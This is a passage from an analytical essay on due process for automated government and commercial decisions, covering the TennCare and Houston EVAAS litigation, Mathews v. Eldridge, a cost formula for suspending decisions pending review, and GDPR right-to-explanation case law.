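The commission recommended a clear path to review wherever government automates decisions, a plain-language explanation of how the process works, and access for independent experts to the rules and algorithms.

### Keeping coverage, in principle, in Tennessee

People on TennCare, Tennessee's Medicaid program, can keep their health coverage during an appeal if they ask within 20 days. In 2019 the state began using a system called TEDS, built by the consulting firm Deloitte, to decide who qualified. TEDS applies written rules to the data it holds and can decide without human intervention. In *A.M.C. v. Smith* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee held after a five-day trial that TennCare had violated the constitutional guarantee of due process, the Medicaid Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act.

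Many of the errors began when TennCare moved old records into the new system, TEDS. Michael Hill qualified in a category for people disabled since before the age of 22, in which Social Security income does not count toward the limit. TEDS wrongly placed him in a category that counted more of his income, which put him over the limit. His sister appealed five days after the notice, and his lawyers sent information supporting his eligibility ten days later. In September, with the appeal still open, TennCare notified him that it had ended his coverage as of July. It admitted this mistake in October, after his lawyers called, but took until the following April to review his Social Security information and accept that he had been eligible.

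DiJuana Davis had no chance to appeal before her coverage ended. TennCare had merged her family's case with another family's because the two had the same case number in the old system, so her mail went to the wrong address. When she failed to answer letters she had never received, TEDS ended coverage for her and her five children. She lost her place for surgery that TennCare had already approved. TennCare restored the family's coverage after seven weeks and backdated it, but by the time Davis tried to have the operation, she was pregnant and could not. The judge found that she then had significant complications that the surgery would have prevented.

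TennCare could not tell which other families it had sorted wrongly, and relied on them to appeal or apply again. This was difficult for families whose letters were going to the wrong address.

The letters made it hard to spot a mistake. TEDS assembled them from templates using if-then statements, and each one said that TennCare had "looked at you for different kinds of coverage" before deciding. Because of errors in the system, that was not always true. Before December 2022, letters ending coverage cited a 95-page collection of rules without identifying which one applied, and more than 179,000 people received this citation. A TennCare director testified that she knew the law required a specific citation, but that other changes to the system had seemed more urgent.

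A more specific letter could also mislead. In June 2023, TennCare wrote to Patrick Guyton that the income limit for "the kind of TennCare Medicaid you get" was $914 a month, and gave an income below $914 as a possible reason for a hearing. His income was higher, so anyone who trusted the letter would have concluded that he had no case. But he belonged to categories with higher limits. The error began when an employee looked for a marker in the usual place in TEDS and did not find it. The right to continued coverage kept Guyton insured, largely because his mother knew about the higher limits and appealed before the cutoff. TennCare conceded the mistake about a month later.

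TennCare also limited hearings to people whose appeals raised a "valid factual dispute", meaning a claim that would entitle them to coverage if it were true. Grusin and Edwards (2024), lawyers for the organization that helped bring the suit, describe this in *Case Explainer* as requiring people to prove at the outset that they would win. As worded, the policy required only an allegation, which is closer to Huang and Grote's triggering standard than to their overturn standard. But in practice, people had to identify the agency's mistake from a letter that did not show how the agency had reached its decision. The judge held that the policy denied people hearings they were entitled to.

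Carlissa Caudill, who had severe lung disease, qualified automatically for TennCare coverage because she received a federal disability benefit. TennCare did not ask about that benefit in its questionnaire. When she appealed, TennCare asked her to identify its mistake, and when she did not answer, it closed the appeal and ended her coverage. She avoided treatment for the next two months, partly because TennCare had warned her that she might have to repay the cost of care received during an appeal. The agency checked her records only after lawyers sent it a letter.

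Nobody has established how many of TennCare's terminations were wrong. The figure of 179,000 is the number of people who received a defective legal citation, and many of them may not have qualified for coverage anyway. WKMS (2024) reported the plaintiffs' allegation that about 250,000 children lost coverage because of paperwork problems, but the judge did not adopt that number. He decided 10 of the 15 disputed issues at least partly in the plaintiffs' favor, but held that they had not proved some claims, such as that TennCare broke a duty to hold hearings within 90 days.

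The ruling did not restore anyone's coverage. The plaintiffs had asked the judge to reinstate every class member without coverage until the state could review their eligibility reliably, which would have amounted to suspending the terminations after they took effect. He sent the parties to mediation first, according to Georgetown CCF's *Federal Judge in Tennessee Sides with Individuals Terminated from Medicaid*. The *Agreed Order Granting Motion to Alter or Amend the Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee, 2024), issued more than four years after the case began, then clarified that the ruling was not final and that the time to appeal had not started.

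Florida's experience casts doubt on the usual defense that better notices are too hard to produce. In January 2026, a federal judge ruled that the state's Medicaid termination notices were unconstitutional. The case covered nearly 500,000 people whom the state had found to be over the income limit without explaining how it calculated their income. Florida had argued for years that a fix would be difficult and costly, but it sent nearly a million corrected notices within months of the order, according to Florida Trib's *Florida said it couldn’t fix confusing Medicaid notices* (2026). The state is appealing and, as of that article, had not permanently repaired the underlying system.

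Errors like Tennessee's have also appeared in Michigan's Medicaid system. A KFF Health News investigation found that the system had wrongly denied disabled people coverage or steered them into more limited benefits. One of them was Marie Noon, a former bank manager whose application failed in 2025. According to a lawyer quoted in IBTimes UK's *Medicaid Denials Hit Disabled Americans as $768 Million Deloitte Systems Fail*, the state already had proof of her disability, but the system had not registered it and applied the wrong income formula. She paid hundreds of dollars for treatment before the state approved her the following January. Deloitte, which runs the system, says it does not routinely cause such denials, and Michigan says it knows of no widespread problem.

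### A score that teachers could not check

Teachers in Houston could respond before the school district acted, but they lacked the information they needed to do so. The district rated teachers partly with a statistical model called EVAAS, which estimated how much a teacher's students had gained on standardized tests compared with what their earlier results would predict. The district used low scores as grounds for ending teachers' employment. SAS, a software company that also supplied fraud-detection software to Michigan's unemployment agency, owned the model and kept its source code and equations as trade secrets.

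The teachers' union sued, and in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) a federal judge let its main constitutional claim go to trial. Under earlier cases, a public employer dismissing someone with a protected interest in their job must explain the reasons in enough detail for the employee to show any error in them. The judge noted that a data-entry mistake or a bug in the code could make a score wrong. The district did not check the scores, and it conceded that teachers could not verify them independently. A teacher could therefore describe her lessons at a hearing but still be unable to show that her score was wrong.

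Even if someone found an error, the district might not have corrected it. Each teacher's score depended on how other teachers' students had done, so correcting one score could change everyone else's, and the district had acknowledged that it might not promptly rerun the analysis for one person.

The judge rejected the teachers' claim that the scores were too unreliable for the district to use, since the Constitution lets governments act on fairly rough measures. He let them proceed with the claim that they had no way to find out whether the district had calculated their own scores correctly, which did not require them to prove that any score was wrong. He did not order SAS to reveal its code, reasoning that if a secret algorithm is incompatible with a fair hearing, the remedy is to stop basing dismissals on it, and the company can keep its secret. The parties settled that October, before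 trial, and the district agreed not to use the scores to terminate teachers as long as the scores remained unverifiable.

### Readable rules and the people who never saw them

Apart from EVAAS, these systems all ran on rules that people had written, and the averaging used in Michigan and Australia was easy to follow. This supports the claim that most of the documented harm came from simple rules and bad data, and that making a program's logic intelligible would not have prevented it. In some cases, officials already understood the rules. The head of policy at Michigan's agency had advised his director to abolish the logic tree that turned questionnaire answers into fraud findings, and she refused. In Australia, the legal warning was given before the scheme began.

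Nobody had told the woman in the Michigan judge's example that the agency was treating her March wages as January wages. If the agency had sent one sentence saying so to her current address, she might have been able to answer with a payslip. The averaging error was unusually easy to refute, but the agencies' letters did not give the people accused the information they needed to do so. A clear explanation could have exposed many of the errors if it had arrived before the money was gone and if someone had read the reply.

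No explanation would have helped Davis, whose letters went to another family. Caudill's case needed a check of her benefit records, which TennCare could have done without her help. In 2020 it began asking the Social Security Administration to confirm that a person's disability benefit had stopped before denying coverage on that basis. Such a check delays a termination even for someone who never opens the letter, which neither a better notice nor a right to appeal can do.

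These cases are much weaker evidence about learned models. They came to light because someone could show that a particular step was wrong. Someone whom Rotterdam's model ranked too high would have had no such step to point to. Similar court cases about learned models are scarce, perhaps because agencies have used the models less for final decisions, because the models make fewer mistakes, or because their mistakes are harder to prove. The record is not enough to tell which explanation is right. It also contains no common error rate for comparison, since only Michigan reviewed its findings in bulk.

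Michigan could do that review because fraud has a legal definition, and a person rereading the file could check whether the evidence met it. Many machine-learning models instead make predictions, for example of the chance that an investigation will find something. Without an investigation, nobody learns whether the prediction about that person was right, and even an investigation that finds nothing doesn't show that a 30 percent estimate was wrong.

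EVAAS is the closest of these systems to a learned model, since it estimated its scores from data. Had SAS released the code and the data, a teacher's expert could have rerun the calculation and caught a bug or a wrongly entered test result. If the rerun produced the same score, the teacher would have known that the arithmetic was right, but not whether the score measured her teaching.

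## When holding a decision back is worth the delay

Eldridge had received Social Security disability benefits since 1968, for chronic anxiety and back strain. In March 1972 the state agency that monitored his condition sent him a questionnaire, and he answered that he was no better. After getting reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, the agency wrote to him that it believed his disability had ended, gave its reasons and offered him time to send more evidence. He replied that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back, and that the agency already had enough evidence of his disability. In July he learned that his payments would stop after that month. Unlike many of the people MiDAS accused, he had been able to answer before he lost anything, but only on paper. To get a hearing in person, he would have had to wait more than a year without the money.

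He sued, arguing that *Goldberg v. Kelly* entitled him to a hearing first, and two lower courts agreed. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him, six to two, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The majority set out three factors that American courts still weigh when deciding how much procedure the Constitution requires before the government takes something from a person: what the person stands to lose; how likely the existing procedure is to lead to a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would help; and how much that safeguard would burden the government.

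The majority thought disability benefits differed from welfare because people did not have to be poor to receive them. A disabled worker might have savings, a pension or a spouse with a job, and could apply for food stamps if he had none of these. The majority admitted that "the degree of difference can be overstated". Half of disabled workers' families had less than $940 in cash and other liquid assets in 1965, and someone too disabled to work cannot take a temporary job while he waits. Justice Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that after Eldridge's payments stopped, a lender foreclosed on his home, creditors repossessed the furniture, and he, his wife and their children slept in one bed.

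The majority also thought a hearing would catch fewer mistakes in disability cases than in welfare cases. Welfare disputes often depended on whether a witness was telling the truth, whereas disability decisions relied mostly on written reports from doctors who had examined the person. A witness's honesty might matter in a few disability cases, but the majority held that procedural rules should fit typical cases. Eldridge could send in more evidence, and a representative of his choice could read the whole file.

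The two sides disagreed about how often the agency was wrong. Eldridge's supporters noted that 58.6 percent of the people who lost at the agency's internal reconsideration and then appealed eventually won. The Court preferred to count reversals as a share of all decisions to deny benefits, which gave 12.2 percent. About three-quarters of those reversals came at reconsideration, where the median wait was two months, and leaving them out lowered the figure to 3.3 percent.

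The majority expected that nearly everyone would appeal if payments continued until a hearing, and that the government would recover little of what it paid to people who lost. It added that this money might come from other claimants, since welfare programs have limited funds.

### A break-even test

The Court did not put numbers on the three factors, and nobody could do so precisely. A rough formula is still useful for seeing which facts matter most. Let p be the share of adverse decisions that are wrong, q the chance that a review before the decision takes effect catches a wrong one, H the loss averted by catching it, C the cost of delaying a correct decision, and R the cost of one review. Suspending every decision until someone has reviewed it pays when

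p × q × H > (1 − p) × C + R

Suppose q is 0.6, H is $3,000, C is $150 and R is $100. These figures are invented, as are all the others in this section that illustrate the formula. If 10 percent of 1,000 decisions are wrong, reviewers catch 60 of the 100 mistakes and prevent $180,000 in losses. Delaying the 900 correct decisions costs $135,000 and the reviews cost $100,000, so suspension costs more than it saves. If 20 percent are wrong, suspension prevents $360,000 in losses and costs $220,000. Suspension breaks even when p is (C + R) ÷ (qH + C), or about 13 percent.

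H depends on whether a later appeal would correct the mistake. If a person would win her appeal and get all her money back, H is only what she suffers in the meantime. If nobody would ever correct the mistake, H also includes the lost benefit itself. The case for suspension is therefore stronger where later appeals work badly. Similarly, C should exclude any money the agency later recovers. An agency that pays out $600 during a two-month review and later recovers $450 has lost $150.

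The following table shows how the break-even error rate moves as the invented figures change.

| Situation | q | H | C | R | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 0.6 | $3,000 | $150 | $100 | 13% |
| Harm ten times as large | 0.6 | $30,000 | $150 | $100 | 1.4% |
| Slow review | 0.6 | $3,000 | $900 | $100 | 37% |
| Review that catches few mistakes | 0.1 | $3,000 | $150 | $100 | 56% |
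| Two-day hold with an automatic records check | 0.3 | $3,000 | $10 | $5 | 1.6% |

A review that catches no mistakes is never worth the delay, however many decisions are wrong. The hearings open to Houston's teachers were close to that, because nobody at them could check a teacher's score. The records check catches only half as many mistakes as the full review, but it adds so little delay that it is worth doing even for a fairly accurate system.

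Checking a decision before it takes effect can also become less burdensome over time. Parkin (2012), in *Adaptable Due Process*, describes how this happened with frozen bank accounts in New York. State law protected welfare money from debt collectors. Yet in 1983 Cynthia McCahey, a mother of three, found her account frozen when it held only welfare money. She could not use it for four and a half months and fell behind on her rent. A federal appeals court weighed the *Mathews* factors and upheld the procedure, because debtors with advance warning might hide their assets.

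Twenty years later, Dennis Mayers brought a similar challenge. By then the government paid disability benefits electronically with an identifying tag, so a bank could check for the tag before freezing an account. In 2005 a federal judge found that the cost of this check would be "negligible" and concluded that the old procedure no longer met the constitutional standard. A different judge had rejected the same argument three years earlier, holding that the appeals court's ruling was binding. Parkin, one of Mayers's lawyers, argues that courts should redo the *Mathews* weighing whenever the facts behind it change. That seems right for automated decisions in particular, since an agency that saves money by automating decisions can often save money on checks the same way.

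### Losses that money cannot repair

Tennessee eventually restored DiJuana Davis's coverage, but too late for her operation. Back payment can't make up for that, and the harm is hard to express as a dollar figure in the formula.

H does not always need an exact figure. With the starting values for the rest of the formula and an error rate of 5 percent, suspending a decision is worthwhile if H is more than about $8,100. An official then only has to judge whether losing an operation is worse than losing $8,100, which is much easier than putting an exact price on the loss. An agency puts an implicit price on such losses when it decides how long to wait and how carefully to look, even if it agrees with people who object to weighing them against administrative costs and never states a figure.

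The formula also counts a dollar of gain or loss equally for everyone. A dollar matters far more to a household with no savings than to a state treasury, and that difference was a large part of the reasoning in *Goldberg*. Anyone who accepts that reasoning should use a higher H for poor households than their lost income alone would suggest.

### When only some people appeal

Many systems suspend a decision only if the person asks. In that case, p should be the error rate among the decisions people challenge, which may be very different from the rate among all decisions.

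Suppose that 80 of 1,000 decisions, or 8 percent, are wrong. On the starting figures, holding back all 1,000 would cost $94,000 more than it saved. Now suppose that half of the 80 people with wrong decisions appeal, along with a tenth of the other 920. Of those 132 appeals, 40, or 30 percent, concern wrong decisions. Suspending only the 132 appealed decisions would save $45,000 more than it cost.

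The other 40 people with wrong decisions get nothing from this arrangement. They may not have received the letter, as Davis did not, or may have feared owing money if they lost. The saving also depends on people with weak cases not appealing. If everyone appealed to keep their payments coming, as the Court predicted in *Mathews*, the error rate among appeals would fall back to 8 percent. A duty to repay, like the one in the food-stamp program, discourages weak appeals but also some good ones.

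The figures in *Mathews* are hard to use for the same reason. The 58.6 percent reversal rate describes people who persisted after losing once, and it would probably fall if appealing kept the payments going. The 12.2 percent figure covers all denials, but it counts unchallenged mistakes as correct decisions. Some reversals also rested on new evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that doctors carried out fresh examinations in 30 to 40 percent of appealed cases, so a person could win because the file had improved, even if the first decision had been reasonable.

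### One fault, thousands of decisions

The calculation so far assumes that mistakes are scattered at random, but a software fault can affect a whole group at once. Suppose an agency issues decisions in batches of 10,000. In nine batches out of ten, 2 percent are wrong. In the tenth, after a bad software update, 80 percent are wrong. The average is 9.8 percent, which is below the 13 percent break-even rate, so an agency that looked only at the average would hold none of the batches back. The bad batch would wrongly affect 8,000 people and, at $3,000 per person, cause $24 million in damage.

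Staff can identify the bad batch without reading every file. If they review 50 files from each batch before it takes effect, they can expect to find about 24 mistakes in the bad batch and fewer than one in an ordinary batch. If this takes two days and each correct decision delayed costs $10, checking all ten batches would cost less than $1 million. Once staff have found the fault, they can correct it for everyone in the batch, including people who would never have appealed.

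Individual appeals are a poor way to find such a fault in time. Each person sees only her own letter, and thousands of appeals arriving together lengthen everyone's wait. The agency may also correct the cases it loses without changing the method, as happened with Robodebt in Australia.

Sampling also helps with new systems, whose error rates nobody knows before they are used. A decision-maker could hold all of a new system's decisions at first, review a sample, and shorten the hold if it contains few errors. This delays some accurate decisions, but otherwise the decision-maker learns the error rate from people who have already lost their money, as Michigan did with MiDAS.

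### The dispute over a right to explanation

An explanation makes mistakes easier to catch. If one decision in ten is wrong, H is $3,000 and an explanation raises q from 0.3 to 0.6, it prevents an average of $90 in losses per decision, so it is worth giving if it costs less than that. But some philosophers think people have a right to an explanation, and a right is not supposed to depend on whether each use of it saves money.

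Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, bases this right on an interest she calls informed self-advocacy. It covers a person's ability to tell those in power what she needs, plan her life around their rules, and hold them to account for mistakes. She thinks the interest matters most in institutions that people cannot avoid, such as the welfare system. To count as a right, a protection must guard an important interest under threat, do so better than the alternatives, and impose no burden that anyone could reasonably reject.

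The strongest part of Vredenburgh's argument is about how little most people can do with a test score alone. Kyle Behm applied for a series of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer turned him down. Each application included a personality test, and a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder. His father, a retired lawyer, saw that the tests might be discriminatory and filed a complaint with the federal agency that handles such cases. Vredenburgh argues that most people in Behm's position, without a lawyer for a father, would not have known that the score was evidence of anything. They would need to know the rule the employer applied and why the employer thought it relevant to the job.

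To keep the burden manageable, she asks decision-makers for a general account of their rules rather than a detailed history of each decision, and proposes free experts to help people use it, much as caseworkers once did. Her standard is stricter for decisions that harm people or take away something they are entitled to. She would not allow such decisions to rest on an opaque system if people have no chance to learn how to comply with its rules. She also accepts that explaining why someone lost a benefit cannot get the decision overturned unless there is an appeals process.

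Taylor (2024), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that decision-makers can supply what people need. With a complex model, it may be impossible to identify the factors that made the difference, and knowing them may not be enough. A woman refused a mortgage because she has no long loan history could reasonably ask whether that history matters as a sign of responsible borrowing or only because richer people tend to have one. Taylor thinks it makes little sense to ask a program for reasons of this kind, just as it makes no sense to ask a cloud why it rained. She adds that a right to such answers would expose banks and other institutions to far more scrutiny than bank managers faced. She would instead judge automated systems by their outcomes, such as whether they consistently favor the rich.

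The comparison with a cloud fits the program but not the bank, because people there chose to use the model and can be made to defend that choice. Taylor replies that institutions often keep their reasons secret, but a legislature can require them to disclose those reasons. Her argument is stronger for learned models like Rotterdam's, where the city itself could not explain why a feature had the weight it did. Judging a system by its outcomes also has problems. Outcome figures become available only after decisions have affected people, and a finding that a system treats disabled people well on average would not show whether Arkansas had put Elder in the wrong group. Taylor herself says it is unclear how well outcomes can serve the purposes for which people wanted explanations.

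Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that such a right is usually superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to get what its defenders want. They accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to expose an unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right. The record from Michigan and Tennessee gives their argument some support. Wrong decisions were not rare there, but checking wage or benefit records would have caught many of them without the affected person having to understand anything. But the same record shows how easily agencies omit those checks, leaving the affected person or her family to find the mistake, as Patrick Guyton's mother did.

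Critics also see a double standard, since human officials can be just as opaque as programs and nobody demands the same account of them. Karlan and Kugelberg object that defenders of a right to explanation demand more justification for some automated decisions than for similar matters of science policy. This does not count against Vredenburgh, whose argument covers any institution of the relevant kind, whether or not it uses an algorithm. The best available reason to have special rules for automated decisions is scale, because a program that misapplies the law affects everyone it processes, rather than just one caseworker's clients.

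In the *Journal of Business Ethics*, Cordasco and Véliz raise a more recent objection that applies where the criteria for a decision have to be discovered along the way. They argue that explanations useful for self-advocacy have to be true and open to independent checking, and that requiring such explanations in these settings makes decisions worse. Hiring seems to be such a setting, because no employer has a complete list of what makes someone good at a job, whereas welfare mostly is not, because a statute defines who qualifies. Cordasco and Véliz think fairness, legality and trust can still justify a detailed explanation in particular cases. Trust is also the basis of the general right that Kim and Routledge defend in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*.

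Other critics would focus on supervising whole systems. Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, observed that the debate had focused mainly on explaining decisions to the people they concern. American proposals at about that time nevertheless favored audits and impact assessments over an individual right to contest, while the GDPR combined individual rights with duties on organizations. There is a good case for supervision, because it helps people who never appeal and does not leave the work to those with the least time and information.

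But even a system that passes an audit makes mistakes. If an auditor correctly finds that 95 percent of decisions are right, one person in 20 still has a wrong one, and nobody can tell from the audit who those people are. They need a way to object. Individual challenges also produce information that auditors can use. In Tennessee, lawyers who took up clients' cases exposed errors that the agency had missed or had found but not fixed.

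Respect is another reason to hear people, whatever the error rate. In *Mathews*, the majority quoted an earlier opinion that called a hearing before a grievous loss "a principle basic to our society". On that view, an official who takes away someone's income owes her an answer even if the decision is correct. This is a strong reason to hold a hearing, but it does not settle when to hold it. A hearing next month may satisfy someone who wants to be heard as a matter of respect, but it would come too late for someone who will lose her home before then.

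### Decisions that cannot wait

If a bank lets a suspicious payment go through while it asks the customer about it, a thief may have the money within minutes. Suppose a wrongly blocked payment costs a customer $20 in inconvenience, a successful theft costs $2,000, and contacting the customer costs $5. Suppose 95 percent of the bank's alerts are false and a review would identify every false alert. Reviewing before blocking would then save an average of $19 per alert but cost $105, made up of $5 to contact the customer and an average of $100 in theft losses. The bank should therefore block the payment first and ask afterwards, even though most of its alerts are false.

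Blocking a payment immediately is justified only if the block is short. A customer who waits a day for a transfer loses little, but one whose whole account is frozen for a month may miss her rent, which could cost her more than the suspected theft. A bank that blocks money immediately should therefore review the decision quickly and release the money if it misses a set deadline.

A case is urgent when the loss grows during the wait, however serious the accusation is. Fraud accusations are not always urgent in this sense. MiDAS accused people of having wrongly received benefits up to six years earlier. That money was already gone, so waiting another month would have cost the state very little.

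Two Supreme Court cases on driving licenses show the difference. Georgia used to suspend the licenses of uninsured drivers after an accident unless they put up money for the damage, whoever had caused it. The purpose was to secure payment, not to remove dangerous drivers from the road, and in *Bell v. Burson* (1971) the Court required a hearing first. That hearing could be brief. As the Court later described it in *Mathews*, the state had to establish only probable cause that the driver was at fault. Illinois revoked the licenses of repeat traffic offenders, and in *Dixon v. Love* (1977) the Court let it do so before any hearing, because public safety was at stake and the drivers had already been able to contest each conviction in court.

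A state that took away licenses because a program predicted dangerous driving from, say, age and postcode could claim the same urgency as Illinois. But it would lack the other half of the justification, because nobody would have tested the evidence before the driver lost her license. If the danger is real, the state might still act first, but it should then offer a hearing within days and be ready to show what she did.

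Even when urgency rules out a hearing, a fast check may still be possible. A decision-maker can have a second person or an outside reviewer look at the decision without telling the affected person. The federal appeals court in McCahey's case worried that debtors would hide their money if they had notice. That is a reason not to warn them, but a bank can still check where the money came from before freezing it.

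### Between full delay and none

The procedure in Eldridge was a compromise, with a written reply before the cut-off and a hearing after it. The U.S. Supreme Court had already approved a slightly fuller version for dismissing federal employees, who got a copy of the charges, time to respond in writing and a chance to appear in person before they lost their jobs, and a full hearing afterwards. A written reply beforehand costs little and can catch a wrong date or a confused identity, but it works badly for people who cannot write well and for anyone who has to answer a score without knowing what produced it.

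Another option is to let only part of a decision take effect. New York changed its law in 2008, after Mayers and others had sued. Parkin reports that if a bank can identify protected benefits in an account, it must leave $2,500 available, and it may not freeze the account at all if the balance is lower. The person can still buy food during the dispute, and the creditor can still secure anything above $2,500.

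An agency could do the same with a benefit by paying half of it during a review. The first few hundred dollars usually prevent the worst harm, so half the money might avert 80 percent of the loss. This lowers the break-even error rate only from about 13 to 12 percent on the starting figures, because the review still costs $100. Partial payment helps more where the benefit is large and the review slow. It does not work for things that cannot be divided, such as surgery or a place to live.

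Decision-makers can also suspend decisions automatically when the likely harm passes a set level, and only on request below it. Under the formula, that level is about $8,100 at an error rate of 5 percent. Staff could not estimate each person's loss accurately, so they would need simple categories, such as losing all income, housing or home care. People in those categories would be protected even if they did not open a letter in time.

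American law already had a rough version of this in 1976. Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a smaller program than Social Security that paid disabled people with very low incomes, offered a hearing before it cut anyone off. About 480,000 of the two million disabled workers on Social Security received both payments. If they asked for a hearing, SSI had to hold one before stopping its payment, but Social Security could stop its payment without one.

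Any such line leaves out some people who will be badly hurt. Eldridge's benefit was not means-tested, so he had less protection, and he lost his house. An agency could let people in his position ask for suspension on grounds of hardship, but they would have to prove it within days, probably before they had missed a mortgage payment.

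## What the law says a person must be told, and when

If someone has ten days to ask for a suspension, an explanation is useful for that request only if it arrives in that time. Legislators seldom considered this when they set deadlines for explanations. The GDPR generally gives an organization a month to answer a request for information, and two more months if the request is complex. If a person asks for an explanation on the day she learns that a payment will stop in ten days, the answer could lawfully arrive more than eleven weeks after the payment stops.

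### The dispute over Articles 15 and 22

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with a legal or similarly serious effect on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. For contracts and consent, the organization must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorizes such decisions must itself provide the safeguards. Article 22 does not mention explanations or require organizations to suspend a decision while someone contests it.

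Article 15 lets a person ask an organization what data it holds about her. If the organization makes decisions covered by Article 22, it must also give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences. Articles 13 and 14 require organizations to provide similar information without being asked, either when they collect the data or soon after obtaining it.

Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this gave people a right to have a particular decision explained. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* that it did not. They distinguished between describing a system and explaining a decision. A bank that says it scores applicants on income, debts and payment history has described its system. To explain a decision, it must tell an applicant,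 for example, that it refused her loan because she had missed two payments.

They argued mostly from the GDPR's wording. The regulation mentions an explanation of "the decision reached" only in recital 71, and recitals help courts interpret an EU law but do not create rights by themselves. Articles 13 and 14 use the same phrase about logic as Article 15, and they usually apply before there is any decision to explain. Article 15 also refers to "envisaged" consequences, which suggests that it requires a description of what may happen rather than an account of what has already happened.

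Selbst and Powles (2017) replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* that information is meaningful only if the person can do something with it, such as contest a decision. They also doubted the distinction, because if a program always gives the same output for the same input, someone who knew exactly how it worked and what data it held about her could work out her result. That was true of the RUGs method in Arkansas and, in principle, even of Rotterdam's model.

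The EU's Court of Justice had to settle who makes an automated decision before it could rule on what the affected person must be told. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a loan applicant a poor score, and a bank refused the loan. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but kept the weight of each item secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the law would have a gap, because the agency would have made no decision and the bank would not know how the agency had calculated the score. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, which binds an organization even if the affected person never objects.

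A decision can therefore fall under Article 22 even if a human signs it. Rotterdam's officials opened the investigations themselves, but few decisions could depend more on a score. Whether an investigation affects someone seriously enough for Article 22 is a separate question. The ruling is less helpful when a caseworker considers a score alongside a thick file, because nobody can say exactly when she starts to draw strongly on the score.

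### A ten-euro phone contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) arose after a mobile phone operator refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer, whom the judgment calls CK. An automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as unable to afford it.

Austria's data protection authority ordered the company to explain the logic to CK. The company had already told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it went to court, claiming that its trade secrets excused it from telling her more. In October 2019 a federal court found that the company's explanation was insufficient. CK asked the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, to make the company comply. The city refused because it thought the company had done enough, although the company had told her nothing more since the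 ruling. She then sued the city.

The Vienna court that heard this case had reason to be suspicious, because the information the company had sent CK, including a score, showed very good credit, while the profile behind the refusal showed the opposite. The court appointed an expert, who proposed that CK receive the data used about her, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data got the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before hers and the six months after, so that she could check all this.

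The Vienna court referred the matter to the Court of Justice, which chose a different standard. On February 27, 2025, it held that a person can require the organization to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The Court reasoned that people need this information mainly so that they can use their Article 22 rights to put their side and contest the decision, and that those rights would not fully protect someone who could not first understand the reasons. It called this a "genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. The ruling settles the main point of the 2017 dispute, and it goes against Wachter and her colleagues.

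The explanation must let the person understand which of her data the system used. Neither a bare formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies the duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. An organization cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse. For a credit profile, the Court suggested, it may be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. In an invented example, CK might learn that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two years instead of six months.

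She could check the six months against her own records, but she would have to trust the company about the two years. The expert's list would have let a specialist redo the calculation, though CK might have understood little of it. The judgment therefore favors explanations that people can understand over ones they can verify. It does offer some protection against a false account. If CK's two profiles did differ, the company must explain how it produced the one behind the refusal. But CK was unusual in having an account from the company that plainly did not fit the refusal, and most people have nothing to compare an explanation with.

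A company can no longer refuse outright to disclose information because it is a trade secret. Austrian law had generally denied people access to information if disclosure would compromise a business secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a general rule. A company that claims a secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much she may see. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, such as the list of scores the expert wanted. The Houston judge had left the software company's secret intact and expected the school district to stop relying on the scores. Under the European approach, the decision-maker may be able to keep using the system, but an authority or court examines the information before deciding whether it must stay secret.

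The Court set no time limit for this weighing, and in CK's case more than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in her favor and the judgment in Luxembourg. Under the Court's reasoning, a person should be able to understand the reasons for a decision before she contests it, but the Court did not hold that she must be able to do either before the decision takes effect. Nothing in the judgment would have stopped the operator from turning CK away immediately.

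### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The new version would replace people's right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with a list of conditions under which an organization may make one. It would also allow an organization to treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. That matters to lenders and employers, who find it hard to show that automation was necessary because their staff could often have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the proposal moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

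National governments seemed reluctant to agree to the change. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated February 20, was a draft for their representatives to discuss a week later. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the compromise appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. The draft is not binding. The European Parliament's tracking page, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, lists an advisory committee's opinion of March 18, 2026. Unless the Parliament and the governments both adopt a new text, Article 22 keeps its present wording and the meaning the Court gave it in *SCHUFA*.

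### When the AI Act's right to an explanation begins

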